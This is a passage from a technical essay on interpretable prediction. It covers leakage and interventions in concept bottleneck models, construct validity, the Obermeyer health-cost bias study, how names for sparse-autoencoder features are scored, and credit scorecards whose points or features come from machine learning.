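To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the loss for joint training:

L_Y(f(z, r), y) + λL_C(z, c) + λ_int L_Y(f(c, r), y)

The new term is the task loss with every named estimate set to its true value and the unnamed numbers left as they are. If the loss is cross-entropy, the lowest value that this term can reach for a given r is

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

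The data fix H(y | c), so training can lower the minimum only by increasing I(y; r | c), the quantity that sufficiency requires to be large. The proof assumes that corrections are already localized and that the final layer is flexible enough to reach the minimum. No comparable proof guarantees localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and when training supplies the true wing colour in one fixed place, using it there is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. This hypothesis is plausible and has some experimental support, but it hasn't been proved.

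### Twenty-two named concepts and 500 unnamed activations

The main experiment used the bird photographs with most of the concepts removed. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random 7 of the 28 groups of related attributes, which left 22 concepts for 200 species. The hybrid model passed its estimates of these 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations to a linear final layer. The comparison model had only the 22 concepts and used independent training, which keeps leakage low.

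| Measure | Hybrid with the added loss | Independent, 22 concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Mean AUC on concepts | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Shared inputs among the five largest weights per species, compared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The 4.45 in the last row compares two independent models that started from different random seeds. A hybrid model trained without the added loss shared only 2.01 inputs with the independent model, while five drawn at random from the 522 would share about 0.05. Corrections also worked on the hybrid model, which after several of them was more accurate than the independent model with all its concepts correct.

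These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a model impossible to correct. They also show that the final layer can give its largest weights to mostly the same concepts with and without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the independent model interpretable should not also call the hybrid interpretable.

One reason is that five large weights do not determine a sum of 522 terms. Suppose five named concepts each add 2 points to the score for a species, and each of the 500 unnamed activations adds 0.05. The named concepts then contribute 10 points and the unnamed activations 25, even though the five largest weights all belong to named concepts. These numbers are invented, and the named concepts may contribute a larger share in the real model, but the overlap figure doesn't show which group contributes more.

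Two photographs with the same 22 concept values show the difficulty more clearly. Once somebody has corrected the named estimates, those estimates contribute the same amounts to the species scores for both. If the hybrid model assigns the two birds to different species, the difference comes entirely from the unnamed activations, and a reader cannot say what it represents. Such cases may not be rare. The accuracies imply that the hybrid model was right and the independent model wrong on at least a quarter of the test photographs, and the extra information is the most likely reason.

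Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that experts also often explain their judgements only in part. When the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can explain the outcome no more fully than one with leakage and is much less accurate, so Espinosa Zarlenga sees no argument for choosing it.

That is persuasive for someone who wants the right species and a chance to correct mistakes, but less so for someone who has to check a decision. The independent model's 22 estimates describe the bird incompletely, but in the final layer they and their weights fully determine the output, and anyone can add them up. With the hybrid model, a reader can add up the named terms but is left with a remainder from 500 numbers that mean nothing to her. If the loan formula had such a remainder, the refused applicant could no longer work out that an estimate of 0.55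 for steady income would have been enough, unless the lender also disclosed the remainder and promised to hold it fixed.

### Opaque networks that pass

Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments suggests that the test is weaker evidence of readability. It used an ordinary neural network with no concept loss, so nothing directly trained any unit to predict a concept. During training, the added loss overwrote 22 units in the second-to-last layer with true concept labels. The finished network became more accurate when a person supplied true concept values. The 22 units had also learned to predict their matching concepts, with a mean AUC of 80.79 percent, but the other units in the layer had no named concepts and fed the same output.

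Laguna and colleagues made already trained black-box networks respond to corrections. Their method trains a probe, a small model that predicts concepts from a network's internal activations. When a doctor supplies concept values, the method searches for activations close to the original ones from which the probe predicts those values. The rest of the network then runs from the edited activations. On chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, corrections did not help the original network. After the researchers fine-tuned it for intervenability on a validation set with concept labels, corrections helped it more than they helped a concept bottleneck model. Without corrections, its AUC was also higher than the bottleneck model's, at 0.808 against 0.765.

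A doctor may well prefer the fine-tuned network, but its calculation is no easier to follow, so a system can pass the test and remain opaque. The test is also weaker evidence once designers train for it. A good response to corrections was a sign that the final layer in the early models had learned to use the concepts, but in a model trained on simulated corrections it shows mainly that the training worked.

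Laguna and colleagues also tested post hoc concept bottleneck models, which fit a concept layer and a new final layer to an already trained network. These models have the readable form, but on simulated data with missing concepts, corrections made their predictions worse. On the chest X-rays, corrections improved predictions slightly, left them unchanged or made them worse. A model can therefore have the readable form without responding well to corrections, so an auditor would have to check both.

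### Correcting only some of the concepts

The added loss covers the case in which somebody corrects every concept, but a radiologist with fifty estimates on the screen is more likely to correct two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) examines the effects of such partial corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors, and the paper qualifies the earlier defence.

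It begins with a proof that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent harm. Let c be a named concept and u a missing one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the outcome be y = c + bu. The upstream model produces an estimate z of c, which is wrong with probability p. The model also passes on an unnamed number r, which is 0 if z and u are equal and 1 if they differ. The final layer can recover u by comparing r with z, and it outputs z plus b times the recovered u.

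Take b = 3, c = 1 and u = 0, so the right answer is 1. Suppose the upstream model wrongly estimates z = 0. Since z and u are equal, r is 0. The final layer correctly recovers u = 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. Now a person corrects z to 1. Because r is still 0, the final layer computes u as equal to z, getting u = 1, and outputs 1 + 3 = 4. Correcting z has increased the error from 1 to 3.

Over all cases, the correction raises the average squared error from p to b²p. With p = 0.001 and b = 100, the error rises from 0.001 to 10. Localization holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency falls short by only about 0.011 bits. The proof depends on a final layer fitted to uncorrected estimates, and the example shows how much error such a layer can cause. Espinosa Zarlenga had already granted that the conditions guarantee nothing without a suitable final layer.

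Verghese and colleagues then tested the added loss on the bird photographs. They built 80 lists of 50 concepts and, for each list, trained three hybrid models with 32 unnamed numbers each. For each model, they followed 512 random orders of correction, from no concepts corrected to all 50. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss over the test photographs rose above its starting value at any point.

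| Training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Largest rise along the way | Orders with a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the all-concepts loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With a further monotonic loss | not the target of this term | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

In the version trained with neither the all-concepts loss nor the monotonic loss, correcting all fifty concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198 on average. The all-concepts loss prevented this increase, but some corrections along the way still raised the task loss. The monotonic loss samples single corrections at random and penalises any that increase the task loss. It barely reduced accuracy, which stayed near 78 percent in all three versions. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left more of the differences between species unexplained.

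The average harm behind the 91.2 percent is small. A rise of 0.0054 means that the probability the model gives to the right species falls by about half a percent of its value, as a geometric average. The drop may be much larger for individual photographs, since an average over more than two thousand of them can hide large changes in both directions. Some of the harm may also come from wrong corrections, because the "true" values were labels for single images, which Koh and colleagues had found noisy enough to replace with a majority vote for each species. A real user also would not choose concepts at random. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that random orders can produce implausible combinations, for example when somebody corrects one attribute and leaves closely related ones wrong.

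### Corrections when the data shift

People are most likely to overrule an estimate when a case looks unusual, as with a noisy scan that a radiologist can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied corrections in such cases, mainly by adding random black and white specks to test images.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the result depends on what a correction overwrites. In a standard concept bottleneck model, a correction replaces the estimate with a constant. As a person corrects more concepts, the inputs to the final layer become more like those from clean images, and accuracy on noisy images converges to accuracy on clean ones. Concept embedding models, a leakier design, represent each concept by two lists of numbers computed from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right list,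 but its numbers still come from the noisy image. Even with every concept corrected, these models remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

Noise can severely reduce such a model's accuracy even before any correction. On an incomplete version of the bird task, a concept embedding model correctly identified 74.42 percent of clean images but only 24.08 percent of images with specks on 5 percent of their pixels. In a comparable medical system with the leaky design, a radiologist who corrected every named estimate would remove only part of the effect of the noise, though she could reasonably assume that she had removed all of it.

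The researchers propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that knows only those concepts' true values. Otherwise the user would do better to ignore the image and rely on the corrected concepts alone. Their design, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed list of numbers plus an image-dependent part, which it multiplies by one minus the entropy of the concept prediction. Noise usually makes concept predictions less certain, so the image-dependent part shrinks when it is least reliable. With 5 percent noise and no corrections, MixCEM reached 29.69 percent accuracy. After corrections it usually met the standard or came close, except on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a set of celebrity portraits, where the concept labels were doubtful.

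MixCEM does not always regain its accuracy on clean images when the concept list is incomplete. It may also fail when an image is so damaged that the expert cannot recognise the concept and so cannot supply its true value. In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts concerns about shifted data as legitimate and does not try to rebut them. A successful test on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how a leaky model will respond to corrections on unusual ones.

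## Whether an estimate measures what its name says

A clerk who corrects an estimate has to trust its name to know what its true value would be. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people trust such names too readily, even in models that look completely clear. His 2022 blog post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a small causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations never use the words "rain" or "sprinkler", so the model would give the same results if someone replaced every label with a random string. The same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next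 day's work.

For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what a model's internal quantities correspond to in the world. A programmer who labels a node "tree" hasn't shown that it tracks trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as it would be for a neuron in a neural network. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because their units have no labels that could make people think they know what the units mean.

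A reader commented on the post that its title was too strong. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the probabilistic model more interpretable. If the models needed a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither would be interpretable in any useful sense.

The loan formula gives some support to both. Without its labels it is score = 300 + 200q + 100w, and the refused applicant can still work out that q = 0.55 would have been enough, which she could not do with 5,000 parameters. But she no longer knows what q is, and the reply helps her less than it seems to, because a fair parameter count has to include the upstream model that produced q. Wentworth also goes too far when he treats all labels as equally hard to check. Anyone with the payment records can recompute b, because its name defines it,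 whereas the name of a is only a hypothesis that somebody has to test.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had methods for testing such hypotheses, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply them to scoring systems. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure it, people choose observable quantities and assume that they relate to it in some way, and this choice is called an operationalisation. Income is a common operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist with a large inheritance and few sales. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from treating a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing.

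A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results at different times if what it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. They also describe the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured monthly income over a rolling period. If a claimant received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could calculate her monthly wage as £2,000 and cut her benefit. An upstream model that learned "steady income" from monthly totals could similarly treat a regular salary as no pay one month and double pay the next.

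Construct validity is the extent to which a measure means what its users take it to mean. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the loan estimate a can illustrate:

| Aspect | Question | Example for "steady income" |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Most civil servants should get high values. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A model that counts only salaries misses regular freelance fees. |
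| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that have already proved valid? | The estimate should agree with a careful check of payslips. |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with other constructs more than it should? | Overdrafts should not matter between people with equally steady incomes. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | High values should go with keeping the same job next year. |
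| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | Seasonal workers should get lower values than permanent staff. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Lenders may turn away whole occupations. |

Leakage is mostly a failure of discriminant validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, to be supported with argument as well as data. Agreement with another measure is weak evidence of validity if both have the same flaw, as when two crime-risk scores use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. High accuracy on new cases doesn't establish validity either, because the test data usually rely on the same operationalisation as the training data.

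### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The rule applied to the model's risk estimate was easy to read. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for review. The model's makers had trained it to predict the next year's medical spending, but hospitals took its estimate to measure a patient's need for care.

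The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to medical records and insurance claims. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Counting conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because people who see fewer doctors may receive fewer diagnoses. But blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

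The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost, its actual target, well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The gap came from using cost to measure need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because they had poorer access to care and doctors treated them differently. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated their needs. The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

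To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each predicted. They then examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
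| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models could be called measures of "health risk", and each predicted the other two targets reasonably well. Yet the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubled from the first model to the third. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

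Human review had done little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had picked patients at random within each band of the score, and 26.9 percent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band. Nobody could have found the fault by recomputing the percentiles, and checking the model against later spending would have revealed almost nothing wrong. The researchers found it because they had a separate measure of health, which the score was supposed to represent.

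### Which part of the picture a concept comes from

Unlike the health score, which had the wrong target, concept bottleneck models train on labels for the named concept itself, but their estimates may still not measure what their names say. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. In the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with each of several saliency methods. This happened with both joint and independent training.

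Margeloiu and colleagues also trained joint models on the knee X-rays with only one concept each. The error in the arthritis grade was between 0.44 and 0.50 for all ten concepts, while predicting the grade from a single concept's true labels gave errors from 0.59 to 0.80. So the unit's name made little difference to how well these models predicted the grade.

Saliency maps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing methods might not suit concept models. A single map can also give false reassurance. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the bird's eye was important for many concepts. Someone who saw only the map for eye colour would conclude that the model was using the right part of the image.

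Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the estimate. In one test they blacked out either the part a concept refers to or a part belonging to another concept, and measured how much the estimate changed on its scale from 0 to 1. On the bird photographs, blacking out the relevant part changed it by 0.113 on average, and blacking out an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still gave the same tail colour when the tail was no longer visible, because it could infer the colour from the head and body. On photographs of everyday objects the gap was larger, with an average change of 0.144 for the relevant part and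 0.095 for an irrelevant one.

Guessing what a bird's tail looks like from the rest of its body will usually give the right answer. It fails when the tail doesn't match the body, which is also when a reader would most want to know what the tail looks like.

Raman and colleagues also drew simple scenes in which each position held a square or a triangle, independently of the others, so nothing elsewhere in the picture could help identify a shape. Their models identified every shape correctly, but the most disruptive changes a computer search found outside a concept's region could move its estimate by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Such changes would rarely occur by chance. Masking is a milder test of locality, and under it a standard seven-layer model's estimate moved by 0.500 when the relevant shape disappeared and by only 0.052 when another did. A concept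 embedding model, which is a newer design, resisted the disruptive changes somewhat better but did worse on the masking test, where its estimate moved by 0.380 and 0.355 respectively.

The good masking result on artificial scenes suggests that much of the trouble with the birds comes from the data. The bird labels apply to whole species, so a photograph in which a branch hides the tail still has a label for tail colour, and training rewards the model for guessing it. Many attributes also occur together. If throat colour matched crown colour in 95 of 100 birds, a model that used only crown colour would still predict throat colour correctly for those 95.

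Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this explanation in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), using 10,000 computer-made images of three playing cards, where each concept was a particular card. When the labels described each image and the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70 to 80 percent of their positive relevance on the right card. In another version, some cards always appeared together, such as the two, three and four of hearts, so the training data did not identify which of them a label referred to. For most concepts, the relevance then missed the right card, yet the model's concept accuracy was 99.99 percent, slightly higher than in the versions where relevance fell mostly on the right card. Furby and colleagues also report support for their explanation on chest X-rays. Concept predictors can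 therefore learn the concepts they are named after, but concept accuracy does not show whether they have done so.

### Random words as names

If a prediction depends on what names mean, replacing them with nonsense should make it less accurate. One technique for classifying images uses a language model to describe each class and CLIP, a vision-language model, to compare the image with the descriptions. The descriptions for "tornado" include "dark clouds" and "strong winds", though a photograph can't show wind directly. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced such descriptions with random words and characters and obtained comparable accuracy. Combining the descriptions with the random text often worked better than using either alone, so the descriptions contained some useful information, but much of the improvement credited to them did not depend on their meaning.

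Random strings had not harmed Tapli and colleagues' linear bottleneck models, but their non-linear version was more sensitive. When the researchers gave it meaningless concepts, its accuracy on photographs in 100 classes fell from about 85 percent to about 60 percent. That is still far above the 1 percent expected from guessing, so many correct answers came with a list of meaningless names.

Tapli and colleagues propose a check to run before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, turn the scores into proportions, and compute the entropy. A low value means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum, when all 100 are equal, is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On the 100-class photographs, relevant concepts had an average entropy of 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the bird images, human-chosen attributes reached 4.31 and terms from Roman law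 4.49, so the vision-language model apparently responded only a little more selectively to descriptions of birds than to terms from Roman law. High entropy is a good reason to distrust the concept names, although low entropy would not prove that the right concepts stand out.

### Names for features inside language models

Other systems name their features only after learning them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given input. Each position in the list is a feature, and researchers hope each feature stands for one concept. Some designers build concept bottlenecks from these features. Tapli and colleagues describe one that extracts features from CLIP's image representations and names each after the closest word.

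Language models produce too many features for people to name, typically between 16,384 and 262,144. Researchers therefore have one language model, the explainer, read passages on which a feature is highly active and write a short description. A second model, the scorer, then tests it. As *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describe, three kinds of score are common:

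- In simulation, the scorer uses the description to predict how active the feature is on each token, a word or piece of a word. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, it decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens match the description.

The description used to name a feature can score well even if it is too broad or too narrow, depending on the test. Suppose a feature responds to all spaniels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that a slightly broad description, such as "dogs", does well on detection because it covers every passage that activates the feature. A narrow one, such as "cocker spaniels", does well when a model has to write new passages from the description, because nearly all of them will activate the feature.

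Chen tested how high a score one could get without reading the description. On Neuronpedia, a public website for examining features, the software that prepares fuzzing tests marks more tokens in the negative examples than in the positive ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for the small language model GPT-2. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the negatives, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of 0.969 over 500 features. The language-model scorers reached 0.838. A version of the rule that was not given the number reached 0.902 on another 500 features, again more than the scorers.

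Chen found no sign that the scorers were counting marks, and removing the cue barely changed the score level of the scorer tested. But a score of 0.84 on these examples is still poor evidence for a name, because a rule that ignores the name can score higher. Chen also ran a cleaner simulation test on passages without such cues. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features. The names therefore carry information, although a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11 percent of the variation in activity. Chen shows only that the absolute scores give little information, not that published rankings of features are wrong.

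Other results from 2026 also give reason to doubt the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that scores vary mainly because of choices in the naming and testing pipeline. Chen cites two studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, in which features from randomly initialised language models, or features with random directions, scored close to those obtained with proper training. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats automatic descriptions as hypotheses and raises the possibility that a feature responds to abnormal behaviour that its description does not mention.

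Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that language models both write and judge the names, while no true description exists to compare them with. A single low score also doesn't show whether the explainer missed a pattern, such as a spelling or a shared topic, or the feature has no coherent pattern, in which case no description would be right. Features can also divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature for mathematical words may respond to "integral" and "derivative" while another responds to "algebra". Each looks sensible alone, so the problem shows only when the two are compared.

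To address this, Kim and colleagues compare three explainers and three scores, and send doubtful cases to human experts. In a case study, three experts used the system on 16,384 features. They labelled a small set by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Agreement between explainers helps, but as Kim and colleagues recognise, models that learned from similar text may give the same wrong name. The experts' own reading of the examples is therefore the more independent part of the check.

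### Checks that would justify a name

The most direct check compares an estimate with labels that did not come from its training. Furby and colleagues could do this with their chest X-ray data because eight radiologists had labelled the test images, whereas software had extracted the training labels from written reports. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) had people judge whether each concept written by a language model was true of its class, and whether it applied to the ten images that CLIP matched with it most strongly. Only the second judgement tests the estimate, because the first concerns the list of concepts. The researchers sensibly concentrated on the concepts with the largest weights in the final layer, but looking only at the ten best matches cannot reveal images that show a concept and still get a low score for it.

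A model can agree with the labels by inferring the right answer from something else, as it did with tail colour, so agreement is not enough. The next check makes two separate edits to the input, one that changes only the named thing and one that changes only something else. A lender could take real bank statements, add a few overdraft fees without touching the deposits, and confirm that a stays the same. It could then spread the same total income over irregular dates, which should lower a. An edited input may change a model's estimate just because it looks unusual, so the two edits should be about the same size. Raman and colleagues masked both relevant and irrelevant parts for the same reason.

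*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) approximates this check for features in language models, using natural text. Two language models test each other's descriptions on random passages and on harder ones, where the feature is inactive but a very similar feature is active. A description such as "animals" might separate a spaniel feature from random text but would fail on a passage about terriers.

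A name should also mean the same thing for different groups of people. Obermeyer and colleagues state the condition as an equality of averages:

E[H | R, group 1] = E[H | R, group 2]

Here R is the estimate and H is an independent measure of the quantity it is named for. The health score met this condition when H was cost and failed it when H was health, so the choice of H matters as much as the calculation. For the loan, H could be a careful check of income records. Suppose that, among applicants with a = 0.4, the check found a steady income for 40 percent of employees and 70 percent of freelancers. The estimate would then be right on average for employees and 0.3 too low for freelancers, which lowers their scores by 60 points. A freelancer with the refused applicant's figures would have scored 530 with an estimate of 0.7, and the lender would have approved her.

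## Credit scorecards whose features or weights come from machine learning

Traditional credit scorecards avoid some of the trouble with names by scoring only recorded facts, such as the number of late payments in an applicant's file. A scorecard divides each input into ranges, assigns points to each range and adds up the applicant's points, so anyone with the points table and the file can repeat the calculation. But the table does not show how its builders set the points. For more than a decade, credit-scoring companies have experimented with using machine learning to set points or design new inputs, and the result still looks like an ordinary scorecard.

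### From counts of defaults to points

FICO's *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers*, a 2018 white paper from the company behind the predominant US credit score, contains a simplified scorecard with five inputs. One applicant might collect these points:

| Input | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last serious delinquency | None on file | 75 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 30% | 45 |
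| Months in file | 30 | 60 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | 1 | 60 |
| Bank card accounts | 2 | 55 |
| Total | | 295 |

If she reduced her card balances to 15 percent of her limits, she would gain 5 points. These numbers are illustrative. A real FICO scorecard has 12 to 20 inputs, and FICO Score 9 consists of 13 scorecards for different groups, such as people with short credit histories.

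To choose the ranges and points, builders traditionally start from past loans whose outcome they know. FICO's *Combining Machine Learning with Credit Risk Scorecards* describes the usual measure, the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all good cases in the range / share of all bad cases in the range)

A range that contains 40 percent of the good cases and 20 percent of the bad ones has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. A weight of zero means the range has the same mix as the whole population, and a negative weight means bad cases are over-represented.

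The logarithm makes the weights easy to add. If the lender has nine good loans for every bad one overall, the log odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.20. Adding the range's weight of 0.69 gives 2.89, or ln 18, which matches the range's 18 good loans for every bad one. If the lender wants 20 points to stand for a doubling of the odds, this range gets 20 points more than an average one. Inputs usually overlap; a new borrower, for example, tends to have both a short file and few cards. Builders therefore often fit the points for all inputs together to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

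The method needs enough bad cases in every range. FICO describes a home-equity portfolio with a default rate of 0.2 percent. At that rate, 10,000 loans would include 20 defaults. A range with 5 percent of the good loans and one of the 20 defaults would have a weight of ln(0.05/0.05) = 0. If the range held two of the 20 defaults instead, its share of bad cases would be 10 percent and its weight would be ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ −0.69. That one default would lower the score of everyone in the range by 20 points. FICO found that the weights in this portfolio jumped from range to range and that the resulting scorecards predicted poorly.

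### Points copied from a tree ensemble

FICO's solution is a teacher-student method. The teacher is a tree ensemble, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It can have thousands of trees and tens of thousands of parameters, and FICO concedes that nobody could use it to explain a particular score to a borrower or a regulator. The student is a set of scorecards with points fitted to the teacher's scores instead of to the recorded defaults.

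Suppose the range with one recorded default contains 500 loans. The teacher estimates each loan's probability of default partly from similar loans in other ranges. If these probabilities add up to 1.5 in this range and 20 across all loans, the range has 7.5 percent of the expected defaults and a weight of ln(0.05/0.075) ≈ −0.41. Moving one recorded default into or out of the range should change this weight much less than it would change a weight calculated directly from recorded defaults.

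Fahner (2013), a FICO scientist, presented an early version in *Imposing Domain Knowledge on Algorithmic Learning*, using 5,960 home-equity loans, of which 1,189 were bad. He conjectured that the teacher's score acts as a smoothed, less noisy copy of the outcome, so the scorecard's fitted points vary less from sample to sample. Penalising large weights also reduces this variation, but in his experience less effectively.

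The teacher can also learn relationships that a lender would find hard to defend. In Fahner's data, its score rose over some ranges as recent credit inquiries or the debt-to-income ratio increased. He therefore constrained the scorecard so that more inquiries could never add points, and neither could a higher debt ratio once it was above 5 percent. The teacher had also learned that property value matters less for applicants with high debt ratios, which a single sum of points cannot express. Fahner handled such interactions by splitting applicants into groups, each with its own scorecard. The best splits changed from one part of the data to another, and he called finding the best tree of scorecards "an illusion".

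According to FICO, the student for the home-equity portfolio was almost as predictive as its teacher, including on loans from a later period. In a more cautious summary of several projects, Fahner reports that the scorecards sometimes came close to the teacher and that at other times a gap remained. FICO has used the method in a commercial customer management score for the UK.

Once the points are fixed, scoring an applicant does not require the teacher model. As with a scorecard built by hand, an auditor can recompute every decision made with the student scorecard, and there is no upstream estimate through which extra information could leak.

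The reason for the points is opaque. With a conventional scorecard, a reviewer who doubts a weight can count the good and bad loans in the range and repeat the fit. With the student, that count gives 0 where the scorecard uses −0.41, and the difference comes from the joint effect of thousands of trees. A reviewer with the data and code could retrain the teacher and get much the same points. That would confirm that the builders followed their procedure, but it wouldn't explain why the trees rated those 500 loans as they did.

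Later defaults are a good test of how well the scorecard as a whole predicts, wherever its weights came from. They are much less informative about a single range when defaults are rare, which is why FICO used a teacher. If a range has one observed default, the 95 percent interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. So the points that depend most on the teacher are also the hardest to check against outcomes, at least until many more loans have been repaid or defaulted.

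The problem is worse for applicants unlike any the lender has accepted before. FICO's white paper plots four machine-learning models that agree on the training data and diverge outside it. FICO cites this as a reason not to deploy such models directly, but a student model fitted to one of them in that region would reproduce its extrapolations. Constraints can make the points fall steadily as risk rises, but they don't establish how far they should fall.

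### Learned combinations as inputs

FICO's latent-feature method uses machine learning to create scorecard features. In *Deep But Explainable*, Zoldi and Rahman (2019) start with a small neural network that predicts default from credit-file data. Each hidden unit combines several inputs, and FICO calls its output a latent feature. They then change the training objective and remove connections that contribute little. In their example, one hidden unit then depends only on the share of accounts that were never delinquent, and another depends on the number of debts of at least $500 in collection and the total mortgage balance.

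A third unit still has four inputs, which they consider too complex. They train a new network to reproduce that unit's output, simplify it in the same way, and replace the old unit with the new ones. They repeat this until every unit has one or two inputs. A lender can use the simplified network directly, or compute the latent features for each past loan and build a scorecard that includes them.

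Zoldi and Rahman report that a neural network improved on a scorecard by about 15 percent in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS) on a home-equity portfolio. KS is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters who score below it. The 15 percent does not measure the gain from adding latent features to a scorecard. In the same presentation, they put the gain from neural networks on the US FICO Score below 2 percent, so the benefit evidently depends on the portfolio and on how good the existing scorecard is.

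Computer Weekly's *Combining machine learning and scorecards to assess credit risk* describes adding latent features as a way to preserve transparency. Whether this works depends partly on how many inputs each feature combines. If each input has five ranges, a feature of two inputs fits in a table of 25 cells, which a credit officer can read. A feature of four inputs needs 625 cells, and one of ten inputs needs almost ten million. Rewriting complex features as simpler ones therefore makes them easier to read, provided that the lender publishes the functions. The label "collections and mortgage balance" names the inputs but does not show whether a larger mortgage helps or hurts someone with two debts in collection.

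These labels describe only what goes into the feature, whereas "steady income" and "wing pattern" name something in the world that a feature is supposed to measure. If a lender renamed the feature "financial stress", the problems with construct validity would return. Even with these labels, a reader has to look in more than one place to find the effect of a single fact. The mortgage balance may affect the score through its own row and again through a latent feature, possibly in opposite directions.

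### VantageScore's attributes for dormant files

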